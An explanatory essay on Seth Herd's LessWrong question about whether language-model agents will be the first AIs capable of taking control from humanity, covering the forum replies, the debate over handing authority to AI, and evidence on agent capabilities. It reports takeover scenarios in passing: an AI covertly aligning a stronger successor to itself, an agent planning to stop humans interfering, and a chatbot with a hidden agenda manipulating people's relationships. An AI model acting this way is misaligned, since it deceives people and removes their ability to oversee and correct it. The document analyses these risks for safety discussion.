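# Seth Herd's question "Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?"

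## What Herd asked and what he meant by takeover

On 2 March 2025, the alignment researcher Seth Herd asked readers of the online forum LessWrong whether agents built on large language models would be the first AI systems able to take control from humanity. He thought it more likely than not, and he wondered why so few people working on AI safety seemed to treat such agents as a separate subject.

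A large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that developers train largely to predict human text, and then usually train further to make it useful. A model on its own produces output when it receives input, and then stops. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, and the prompts, code, tools and memory stores that let a model do this are called scaffolding. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, while its scaffolding keeps a to-do list and periodically adds the current goal back into the model's input.

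Alignment means making an AI's goals match what its developers or humanity want. On his LessWrong author page, Herd compares the problem to training a dog to eventually run the world, because developers train these systems rather than program them line by line. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and solve problems across roughly the whole range that humans can, though usage varies. *A Definition of AGI*, a framework that scores models on ten cognitive domains, sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Herd complained in *Real AGI* that people apply the term to everything from existing language models to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that reasons, reflects, acts autonomously and keeps learning.

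Herd spent about 23 years building neural network models of how the brain produces attention, memory, decisions and complex thought. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, which funds his alignment work.

### What the 60% measures

Herd's *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?* (2025) is a one-minute read with footnotes longer than the text. He asked the question because he came away from EA Global, an effective altruism conference, with the impression that most alignment people were not explicitly focused on language model agents as a route to takeover-capable AGI. He put the likelihood of that route at "maybe around 60%", which he thought was high enough to deserve specific attention. He supposed that others might think the route quite possible but believe that aligning the model mostly covers aligning the agent. Or they might think such agents are unlikely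 to get there first, perhaps because of doubts he linked to about whether language models can generalize, find new insights or tell their good ideas from their bad ones.

Of the people who give these reasons, only those who expect some other kind of AI to arrive first dispute Herd's 60%. Someone who believes that aligning the model is enough to align the agent can accept that figure, or raise it to 95%, and still see no reason to change what they work on.

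The number is also easy to misread as a forecast of disaster. It is a probability about the type of system that gets there first. To turn it into the probability that a language model agent takes over, one would have to multiply it by at least two others:

P(agent takes over) = P(someone builds a takeover-capable AGI) × P(the first one is a language model agent) × P(that agent tries and succeeds)

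Herd's 60% is most naturally read as the middle factor, though his wording leaves it slightly unclear whether he had already allowed for the chance that nobody builds such a system. A reader who agreed with the 60% but was certain that alignment would work could set the last factor, and therefore the product, to zero. On his author page, Herd gives a separate estimate of humanity's long-term survival, which he puts "in the 50% range, too complex to call".

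The estimate depends just as much on what counts as a language model agent, and Herd defined the category very broadly. In his first footnote, he included any system that uses models substantially trained on human language. The scaffolding can be heavy or light, and may include fixed prompts for different mental jobs, a memory system that stores something after a single exposure, or components for planning and for monitoring the system's own thinking, but none of these is required. Models that also handle images or video qualify as long as language was a major part of their training, and Herd noted that most things people call LLMs are already of this mixed kind. He drew the line at language because he expected these systems to have important similarities for alignment, since in all of them the model generates the "thoughts" while the other parts direct and modify them, sometimes chaotically.

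The definition therefore covers both a chat model in a simple loop with a web browser and an elaborate architecture with separate modules for memory, planning and self-review. Caleb Biddulph, a commenter, asked what a takeover-capable agent *not* based on a language model would look like. He pointed out that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematical proof, had started from a language model. It is hard to find a leading AI system that clearly fails the definition's language-model requirement.

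Herd's question does exclude some kinds of AI. In his reply to Biddulph, he named the alternatives to LLM agents he had in mind: a new approach that does not really rely on a body of text, a system without neural networks, or a language model that stays relatively passive and works step by step at human direction. The other 40% is presumably spread across these.

Such a wide category makes "yes" a cheap answer. Two people could both give it while one imagined a somewhat better chatbot with tools and the other a machine that learns for months on the job, and they would disagree about nearly everything that matters for alignment. After reading the comments Herd added an edit conceding that he had perhaps stated the question too broadly. The better question, he wrote, was "what sort of LMAs do you expect to reach takeover-capable AGI?" (LMA is his abbreviation for language model agent.)

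Herd has since answered the question himself, in a 2026 overview of his research, *my research agenda and work*. He put the chance at "50%-90%, uncertain" that the first takeover-capable AI will be an advanced language model with scaffolding and training that supply what it now lacks relative to humans: lasting memory, a sense of its own uncertainty and errors, and the ability to plan and manage its thinking. He listed purer versions of today's language models as a separate but related possibility. At least some of those would have counted as a yes under the 2025 footnote, so the later prediction is narrower than the earlier one. He gave it at least comparable odds, which suggests that he had grown more confident, but the range is too wide to read much into the change.

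### The replies

LessWrong readers can respond to a question with a formal answer or a comment. Seven months after Herd posted his question, it had no formal answers and ten comments. Four of the comments were Herd's own replies. Tailcalled wrote two, and Vladimir Nesov, Caleb Biddulph, Campbell Hutcheson and Indigo3 wrote one each.

Herd said he was especially curious how many people in the alignment community held each of the two reasons he had guessed at. Five self-selected commenters cannot show that, and most were not trying to. Nesov wrote about whether reliable but uninventive agents could keep AI research going without people, and Hutcheson wrote about why researchers study what they study. Indigo3 claimed to have a dialogue in which Grok 3, xAI's current model at the time, sets out a covert takeover. Indigo3 withheld the dialogue because sharing it would be irresponsible, so nobody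 else can assess the claim.

Only Biddulph addressed what the community believes, and he disagreed with Herd. He had also been at EA Global, and his impression was that most people there did regard language model agents as the main route. Herd asked why, in that case, their alignment work did not deal with the agentic part. There is no survey to settle whose impression was right. They may have noticed different things, since a researcher can expect agents to come first and still work only on the model.

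### Taking control and being given it

Herd does not define "takeover-capable" in the post. The nearest thing to a definition came out of his exchange with tailcalled, who asked whether the models would have to wrest control from people or trick them out of it. The alternative tailcalled described was that humanity does not want control, is impressed by how irreproachable the models are, and hands everything over as fast as it can, while the models only accept the tasks they receive.

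Herd replied that he was distinguishing takeover from voluntarily ceding control. His main worry was that humanity would accidentally lose its choice by building an AGI whose goals do not fit the interests or desires of most people. A takeover-capable AGI is therefore one that could take control against humanity's wishes. An AGI with perfectly benign goals could have this ability and never use it, so the type of system and its alignment are separate questions.

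Herd counts gaining control by trickery as takeover, and he later made part of this explicit in a footnote to *my research agenda and work*. The footnote explains that he prefers "takeover-capable" because people use "AGI" and "transformative AI" for many systems that could not take control of society. He also counts an AI that gains control indirectly by secretly aligning a stronger successor to itself, as happens in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project. An AI that could never win an open contest with humanity would therefore still qualify if people trusted it to help build the next model and it could secretly align that model to itself.

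Herd did not believe that humanity would ever fully give control away. He asked tailcalled why anyone would, when people could have all the benefits and keep the ability to change their minds. He allowed that if humanity accepted *all* of the advice it received, it would have ceded control temporarily. Then tailcalled asked what happens if people think they are ceding control temporarily but turn out to be wrong, because the systems of power have meanwhile become less and less adapted to human ways of dealing with them. Herd did not reply to that comment.

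Some evidence on his doubt arrived in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and his 2024 essay sketching a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam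 Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both publicly supported keeping humans in control.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him in Newsweek calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. He compared the matter to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern society, but he distinguished that from letting it complete a task from beginning to end. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he thinks such automation is clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but that he would slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI on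 its own. Axios stood by its story.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, did not accept the denial, arguing that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. He called the Axios framing uncharitable because anyone running a coding agent already lets an AI make some decisions.

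Whoever is right about Amodei, the dispute shows that Herd's doubt rests on a weak premise, that people can keep a veto and lose nothing by it. The case for handing over control, as Mills reports it, starts from the point that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, every hour that a person insists on driving adds avoidable risk. In medicine or disaster prevention, keeping a veto would also do harm, and more of it as the machines improve. Amodei answered that societies should accept that harm. His position is respectable, but he concedes that the harm exists, so people do have a motive for ceding control that Herd's rhetorical question left out.

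A handover may also happen without many people favouring it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they feel it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Ball wants people to reject it. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the opinions were his own. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone building AI at a large lab who told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrives. She had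 been in San Francisco for three weeks, and her anecdote doesn't show how common this view is there. Mowshowitz argues similarly that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He writes that the only less doomed alternative he knows of is to refrain from building superintelligence.

Herd's doubt therefore holds up reasonably well as a claim about what humanity would knowingly choose. No head of a leading lab defended a full handover in this dispute, and Williams describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public. The doubt is much weaker as a forecast. Humanity as a whole also may not be the one choosing. In his August 2026 essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd thought it fairly likely that one person or a small group would end up with power over superintelligence.

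The handover that tailcalled described could consist entirely of tasks, so Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks does not answer tailcalled's worry. A ministry might let AI draft its rules, then check compliance, then hear appeals, with each step reversible at the time. After some years the rules could be too long and change too fast for any official to follow, and taking the work back would mean rebuilding the ministry. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar fear that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. The AI systems would end up in control without anyone seizing it. They might never have been capable of takeover in Herd's sense, and his 60% does not cover them.

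## How a language model agent could become capable enough

Herd's estimate rests on the claim that developers can turn language models into AGI by improving and combining existing parts, without a scientific breakthrough. The third footnote of his question links to a "brief abstract argument" for this claim, which he had written as a comment in a discussion of how soon AGI might arrive.

Herd began by comparing the language models of early 2025 with people, using terms from psychology. He rated the models as excellent at language, semantic memory (general knowledge, such as the capital of France) and working memory (the information a person or model can keep track of at one time). They had almost no episodic memory, which holds particular experiences, such as what went wrong in yesterday's meeting. They were also poor at executive function, which is the ability to manage one's own thinking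 by choosing subgoals, keeping attention on them and noticing when a plan has failed.

Herd thought the gaps were smaller than they looked, because filling these two would do much to fill the rest. He considered agency almost trivial, since a developer can repeatedly prompt a model to work toward a goal with its tools. An agent that remembers its earlier attempts and manages its thinking should then cope with long tasks, because the model is already capable enough for most of the individual steps. It could also teach itself by choosing what to remember or practise. Herd argued that people master most jobs this way, rather than by repeating the whole job many times. He gave taking over the world as an example of a task so new that an agent would need to teach itself.

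In a footnote to the question, Herd added that people are also rather weak at finding new insights, generalizing and judging their own ideas when they rely on System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic. They do better with System 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and step-by-step. He expected developers to give agents similar System 2 habits, either by training the model or scripting the habits into its scaffolding.

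The idea goes back to 2023, when hobbyists were building the first such agents. The best known was AutoGPT, a program that prompted GPT-4 to split a user's goal into subgoals, act on one, judge the result, and then try again or move on. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd pointed out that in an ordinary chat the user does this work by setting the goal, writing the prompt, judging the answer and following up if it isn't good enough. AutoGPT automated this work but did it badly, getting stuck in loops and wandering off task, much as people do after damage to the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, the brain areas behind executive function.

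Herd expected each added ability to make the others more useful. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. It can call the model again to work out which part of the task went wrong. If the problem was the order form, the agent can search its memory for purchases from similar websites. If it never found a hairbrush, it can search for times when the product appeared under another name. Without this analysis, the memory search would return many loosely similar episodes.

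He also warned that the cost of calling large models might hold this approach back, and that progress in the models themselves might overtake it. The second warning proved sound. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned by reinforcement (rewards for good results) to reason at length before answering. It could break a problem into steps, notice a mistake and change its approach without an outside script. Herd later said he was surprised that scaffolding had not made more of a difference sooner, and he agreed that the effort had moved to training. This shift is compatible with his argument, which requires that agents acquire System 2 skills but doesn't specify how.

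One reader objected that a prototype is a long way from a dependable product. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, was described in 2022, and it took about two years to get from there to o1, although the idea was simple. Self-driving cars looked close after a robot race in 2007 but were still not an ordinary product almost two decades later. A system with more interacting parts is also harder to test and train. Herd answered that even simple memory systems were already useful to people building chatbots, and that if an agent could notice and work around its own flaws, its designers would not need to fix each one by hand. But he allowed that without breakthroughs in memory and learning, it might take as much as three years to get from an agent that can learn anything to one that does a substantial amount of work.

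The objection weakens Herd's timetable of five years or less more than his claim about which kind of AI comes first. A delay matters to that claim only if it lets a rival approach get there first. A larger gap is that the argument covers progress only up to roughly human competence. Herd himself expected a period of semi-competent agents that could not yet take over, and he hoped they would alarm people in time.

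### Catching mistakes

A common explanation for why agents struggle with long tasks is that they are not reliable enough at each step. Herd calculates that an agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right has about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of getting five steps in a row right, and about a 0.5% chance of getting fifty right. On this view, developers must add "9s of reliability", going from 90% to 99% to 99.9% per step, before agents can do long jobs.

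Herd accepted the arithmetic but denied that it describes how people work. People make many mistakes in any long project. They succeed by checking each part and redoing the ones that came out wrong.

As an invented example, suppose the agent still gets a step right 90% of the time, but notices 80% of its failures and retries each of those once, again with a 90% chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 97.2%. If the agent can retry every time it notices a failure, the probability is 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.1 × 0.8), or about 97.8%.

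| How the agent works | Five steps | Fifty steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | 59% | 0.5% |
| Notices 80% of failures, retries once | 87% | 24% |
| Notices 80% of failures, retries without limit | 90% | 33% |
| Notices 99% of failures, retries without limit | 99% | 95% |

The model is no better at the work itself in the last row than in the first. The improvement depends almost entirely on how well the agent notices its failures. Unlimited retries add fairly little on their own, because an agent cannot retry a failure it has not noticed.

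These calculations overstate the agent's reliability in some ways. They assume that it never mistakes a success for a failure, that it can undo its actions, and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. But an agent that has emailed the wrong file to a customer cannot take it back, and one that failed because it misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again.

Herd returned to this in February 2026, in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, for example deciding to double-check the set-up of a maths problem before answering. He now suspected that such skills were a major part of the gap between language model agents and competent people. Most of these skills are so automatic that people forget learning them and seldom write them down, so a model's training text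 would contain few examples.

The best evidence Herd found was a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared the reasoning of 18 models with that of people thinking aloud on the same problems. The people spent much more of their time on strategy. The models often checked the same claim twice, and they used a narrower set of approaches on less structured problems, where a wider set would have worked better. Kargupta and colleagues also tried prompting the models to use whichever kind of thinking helped most on a task. This worked well on some problems but made performance worse almost as often.

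Other work that Herd reviewed suggests that models already have some of what they need to judge and correct their own work. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of reasoning models and found signals that tracked whether an answer was correct, though the signals did not carry over very well from one topic to another. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to repeat the same error when asked to criticize their own work. In that case, the arithmetic that assumes each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first does not hold. A modest amount of training in criticism, combined with a structured loop for revising, then produced large gains on difficult maths.

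This supports Herd's view that error-catching is a skill developers know how to train. It is weaker evidence about how far the skill lags today. Much of the research used openly available models from 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, and Herd was guessing when he wrote that the leading models of early 2026 shared many of their weaknesses. The maths results also come from a field where answers are unusually easy to check.

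### Self-improvement without new ideas

An agent might need only some human abilities to start acquiring the rest. Nesov raised this possibility in the highest-rated top-level comment on Herd's question.

Nesov defined agency as skilled use of tools, with high reliability when actions are costly. He thought this alone might sustain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The agents would work like engineers who apply settled methods. Even if they lacked crucial abilities, such as coming up with important new ideas, they might eventually develop them without human input. But he added that lacking these abilities could cancel out the agents' speed advantage. Human-led research might then still be faster, limited mainly by the supply and cost of computing power.

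Herd called this a somewhat separate question. He thought general problem-solving is so useful that progress towards it is inevitable. He wrote that it would be great to have agents only in the limited sense of systems that use tools but can't work alone for long periods or solve new problems. His example of a new problem was "how do I make sure humans don't interfere in my new grand plan?" His argument explains why developers would not stop at Nesov's reliable engineers, but it doesn't answer Nesov's point about speed.

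The time such agents could save depends on how much work they leave for people. Suppose, for illustration, that agents took over a quarter of the labour that research requires and did it instantly. The same staff would then finish the remaining 75% in 75% of the time, so research would go about 1.33 times as fast. If agents took over 90% of the labour, research would go ten times as fast, unless computing power ran short first.

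### Learning on the job

Herd edited his question to ask what sort of language model agent would become capable of takeover. Part of his answer is an agent that keeps learning while people use it. He and others wrote a series about such agents, which he lists among his June 2026 posts. The series defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. An effective one updates constantly and gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently, without badly damaging the abilities it already has.

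Herd and his co-authors identified five parts of an agent that can change in this way:

- The model's weights, the numbers inside the neural network that training adjusts. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has updated its model from users' sessions as often as every five hours.
- The context window, the text the model can process at one time, which might hold a long record of earlier successes and failures.
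- Memory banks outside the model, such as a file of notes that a coding agent reads before it starts work. A bank can also store compressed neural activity that people cannot read.
- The scaffolding, for instance a rule about when to plan and when to act.
- The tools, including new ones that the agent writes for itself.

Early forms of continual learning therefore already exist, and the disagreement is about how far the simple ones can go. Dean Ball changed his mind in February 2026 after using new coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his old projects and find, for example, that a particular dataset had needed an extra processing step two months before. He saw no reason not to call this learning on the job, and it had required no breakthrough. Mowshowitz likewise expected notes and context to be "plenty good enough". He pointed out that a company that trains something into one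 model's weights must train it again when the next model arrives a few months later.

Herd and his co-authors thought that some kinds of learning probably require changing a model's weights, because models handle many interrelated ideas poorly when those ideas are only in the context window. They gave the example of Talkie, a model that lacks modern training data. It would probably produce more useful science if it were trained on modern data than if it were given descriptions of modern discoveries in an enormous context window. But careless training on new experience can erase old skills, and it is often unclear what an agent should learn from a day's work.

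If Ball and Mowshowitz are right, most of Herd's no-breakthrough argument holds, because better notes require only ordinary engineering. If weights must change, the argument depends on a research problem that was still open when the series appeared. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an October 2025 essay, argued that long-term memory would need a breakthrough, but perhaps only one of the size that the field produces fairly regularly. Agents may also help solve the problem, since improving how agents learn is part of AI research. Weight updates could also alter an agent's goals, so they are a concern for alignment too.

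Herd and his co-authors also surveyed AI safety researchers on an earlier draft. They described the survey as fairly low-effort. Only ten people responded, one of whom asked them not to present the answers, and respondents could skip questions. Four of the six who answered thought it more than 50% likely that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners, and three thought it more than 70% likely. They counted an AI as transformative if it could do, without supervision, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. But five of seven thought it less than 50% likely that such agents would be widespread within three years.

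Those two results are consistent if the respondents expected transformative AI to take longer than three years, or to appear first inside a company. One respondent put the chance of widespread use within three years at 40%, but thought 65% might be right for working prototypes still held back by cost, reliability or security. Another suspected that companies' internal agents might already share much of what they learn through common code and instruction files. Prototypes matter more than widespread use for Herd's question, because the first agent capable of takeover would not have to be on sale.

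## Why another kind of AI might get there first

People who doubt Herd's 60% estimate usually point to something they think language models cannot do. Herd linked to three such doubts, about whether language models can have new insights, solve unfamiliar problems and judge their own ideas. All three were reasonable in early 2025, but only the last is still hard to dismiss. Even if language models can't judge their own ideas, another kind of AI will get there first only if somebody builds it in time.

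### New insights

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, wrote that language models "have never done anything important". He said they had apparently memorized more than any person could, yet had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. He called this a crux, meaning a counterexample would change his mind.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski asked LessWrong for counterexamples and offered one he had heard secondhand. A chemist could not get a step in a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a different setup, which worked, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. Demski thought this plausible because models seem to piece together facts that no single document states. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances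 between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris.

The other examples people offered were weak. Google's AI co-scientist had proposed five hypotheses to a team of biologists, including one the team had verified but not yet published. But a reader found that the team had published a related result and given it to the system. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had found a record-sized solution to a problem about arranging points so that no three lie in a line, but it did so by generating millions of programs, a few of which worked. When someone complained that any example could be argued away, Wyeth committed to counting a proof of any open mathematical conjecture, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose.

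Language models met this standard repeatedly in 2026. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the first somewhat famous case to May, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a 60-year-old conjecture. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, no human had thought of the method. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. A month later it released 706 significant results at once.

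Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and they ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

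Claude had help from Alpöge, who had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He noticed that two different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested the step he singled out as most astonishing, which was the length of a chain of transformations that the argument needed. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, and he released the proof before he fully understood it.

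Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt with even less expert help. A staff member who was not a mathematician told an unreleased Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

Wyeth's claim is therefore false by the test he chose. In the autumn of 2026 some sceptics fell back on a narrower claim, that language models do not produce new *concepts*. They called AI mathematics "conceptually stale". By their account, other experts need weeks or months to learn the new way of thinking behind the best human work, but a mathematician with the right background could follow the AI results almost at once. The Riemann proof is harder to follow than that. Rubinstein's guide to it already runs to 265 pages and still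 rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. But the proof may be hard to follow because of its length rather than because it contains new concepts. Williams reports that it is so long and rough that no one can yet say whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

### Unfamiliar problems

The doubt about general reasoning collapsed much earlier. In June 2024 a LessWrong writer called eggsyntax published *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, which defined general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, and to do so in new situations. At the time, models failed at tasks that most people find fairly easy. They were bad at rearranging coloured blocks, and their scores dropped to almost nothing when researchers disguised the problem by renaming its parts. They could not reliably plan a trip or find a time when several people could meet, and they did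 poorly on ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything in the training data. Their apparent reasoning may only have extended examples they had already seen. The post connected these failures to takeover, because an AI that can't schedule a meeting is unlikely to be able to organise a coup.

Some of this evidence was poor even at the time. A reader found that some scheduling problems in the benchmark were unsolvable because the text left out a travel time that the answer relied on. Some of the disguised block problems used strings of random characters and would have confused people too. But eggsyntax's view changed because OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the plain and the disguised blocks. In November 2024, eggsyntax wrote that several of the strongest arguments no longer held. In a later summary, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax considered the question answered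 and gave an 80% chance that language models would reach AGI if progress continued as expected, with AGI meaning the ability to do most cognitive tasks as well as most people.

Wyeth stayed skeptical longer. He suspected that much of the progress was an illusion because models were overfitted to benchmarks or had seen the answers in training, and he trusted one measurement, the time horizon, to reveal this. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes half the time. Wyeth bet Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, that time horizons would level off before they reached eight hours.

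METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 14.5 hours, and later revised the estimate to about 12. Wyeth paid up and said that he had expected for a couple of months that he would lose, but that the score still surprised him. He now thought very short timelines to AGI were more likely than not.

The exact number is less reliable than the outcome of the bet. METR had few long tasks, and by early 2026 the best models were close to solving all of them. Success half the time is also a low bar. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, had a horizon of more than four hours at 50% success but only about half an hour at 80%. An agent trying to take over would presumably need the higher success rate, or the ability to catch its own mistakes. Still, Wyeth had predicted that progress would stall at a particular point, and the models passed it.

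### Telling good ideas from bad

Steven Byrnes, who like Herd works at the Astera Institute, has a doubt that better scores cannot so easily remove. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with only pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, despite having no new data and nobody to mark their work, and people built the whole of mathematics this way.

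In Byrnes's account, people make this kind of progress by generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those without any fixed limit. The selection can rely on outside evidence, such as an experiment, or on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Discernment can improve with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, did not need discernment because the rules of chess determine who wins. Similarly, Lean can check whether a formal proof is valid. Military strategy, law and running a business have no such check, and they are closer to what a takeover would require.

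His complaint was that language models' selection of ideas did not accumulate, not that they lacked discernment altogether. A chatbot asked whether an idea is plausible will often give a decent answer. But while a person who realizes that a belief makes no sense can discard it for good, a model of early 2025 could do so only until its context window ran out.

The obvious remedy is to train the model on what it works out, but Byrnes explained in 2026 why he expects this to fail. A model cannot learn anything by training on everything it writes, since it already predicts its own output as well as anything could. It would have to think for a while, reach a conclusion, and train only on the conclusion. Some conclusions would be wrong, and training would turn them into confident beliefs that led to further mistakes, so the model would get worse over time. One reader replied that an agent doing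 real work would also gather experimental data and human reviews, and that training on results that survived those checks is quite different from training on raw output. That seems right, but it replaces discernment with outside evidence, so it helps only where such evidence is easy to get.

The mathematical proofs only partly refute Byrnes, because Lean rejected every invalid step, which is exactly the help he said human mathematicians never needed. But Lean only checks whether a step is valid. It can't identify which of a million valid steps will help complete a proof, and nobody reaches a 17-million-line proof by trying steps at random. Claude, or Claude and Alpöge together, must have had a good sense of which ideas were promising. The proof is therefore real evidence of discernment in mathematics, where models have had a great deal of practice with a perfect check on their work, but much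 weaker evidence of discernment in strategy or business.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, made a similar distinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

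Data on where AI has sped up discovery don't clearly support either picture. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, from August 2026, compares public records across several fields. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used program, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, many of them found by AI. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, even before the autumn's results. But METR found no clear change in the pace of algorithm optimization, which includes the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entries in that contest are judged by training time, so if easy checking were all that mattered, progress there should have sped up too. METR suggests several explanations, including differences in how much people spend on AI in each field and the possibility that AI companies keep their best improvements secret. Such secrecy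 would matter a great deal here because it would hide progress in the work that leads to stronger AI.

It is also uncertain how much discernment a takeover needs. Byrnes leans towards thinking that an AI would need conceptually new ideas to cause human extinction, but he does not find this obvious. Language models have absorbed almost everything that anyone has figured out, and he points out that chatbots have already formed strong relationships with people and changed what those people want. A chatbot with a hidden agenda could use such relationships to ask for favours. Another participant in the discussion replied that the hard part would be coordinating thousands of favours towards a distant goal without anyone noticing. He expected such an attempt to end in a major disaster, something like a huge AI cult, but not in takeover.

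### A ceiling near human level

A more comforting version of the same scepticism is that agents will work but won't advance much further. The September 2025 post *These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control* argued that their intelligence seems to max out at about the level of a smart human. They would not invent a technology, such as nanobots, that gave them a decisive advantage. Nor could they easily improve themselves, because a better model needs a new training run, which takes weeks or months and resources that people control. The author's worry had shifted to a later kind of AI that could do what the human brain does, perhaps built by a small group in a basement.

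A commenter objected that language models are far above people in some abilities and below them in others, so they do not level off at a single level. Herd agreed that their abilities are uneven but was not convinced that all of them would rise above the level needed for takeover.

In 2026 it became clear that "smart human" is not a general ceiling on what language models can do. A language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of very smart humans had failed to do, and just before the announcement forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035. Models are also unusually strong at hacking. METR quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no security training who asked its Mythos Preview model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke to a complete, working attack. Herd's reply to the commenter, that a takeover needs several abilities at once and the weakest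 may be the limiting one, has held up better. Herd also expected that any new science from language models would come in a controlled setting, with the results going to people. The Riemann proof did, although nobody had a reason to hide it.

### The rival

Caleb Biddulph, a commenter, asked Herd what kind of AI might become capable of takeover before LLM agents do, and doubted the two candidates he considered. SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games, learns mainly from video, but it still has to learn language to follow instructions. Biddulph expected language to remain important for many of the tasks people will want done. AlphaProof works entirely within formal mathematics. Its goals concern only the problem it is given, so it would have no reason to seek control of anything else. If developers mixed in real-world problems to change this, they would probably write those problems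 in ordinary language.

Herd's alternatives, such as an AI with no neural network, were only broad categories. Byrnes has developed a rival in more detail than anyone else. He calls it brain-like AGI, meaning a future AI that works the way the human brain does, because somebody has either reverse-engineered the brain or reinvented its methods. It would learn continually from its own experience, by reinforcement, and would plan using its own model of the world. It could pick up a skill the way a person learns to drive, in a few hours of lessons, and go on to found companies or invent new sciences without human examples to copy. Byrnes considers this branch of AI research a "forgotten backwater" now, but he fears that this will change.

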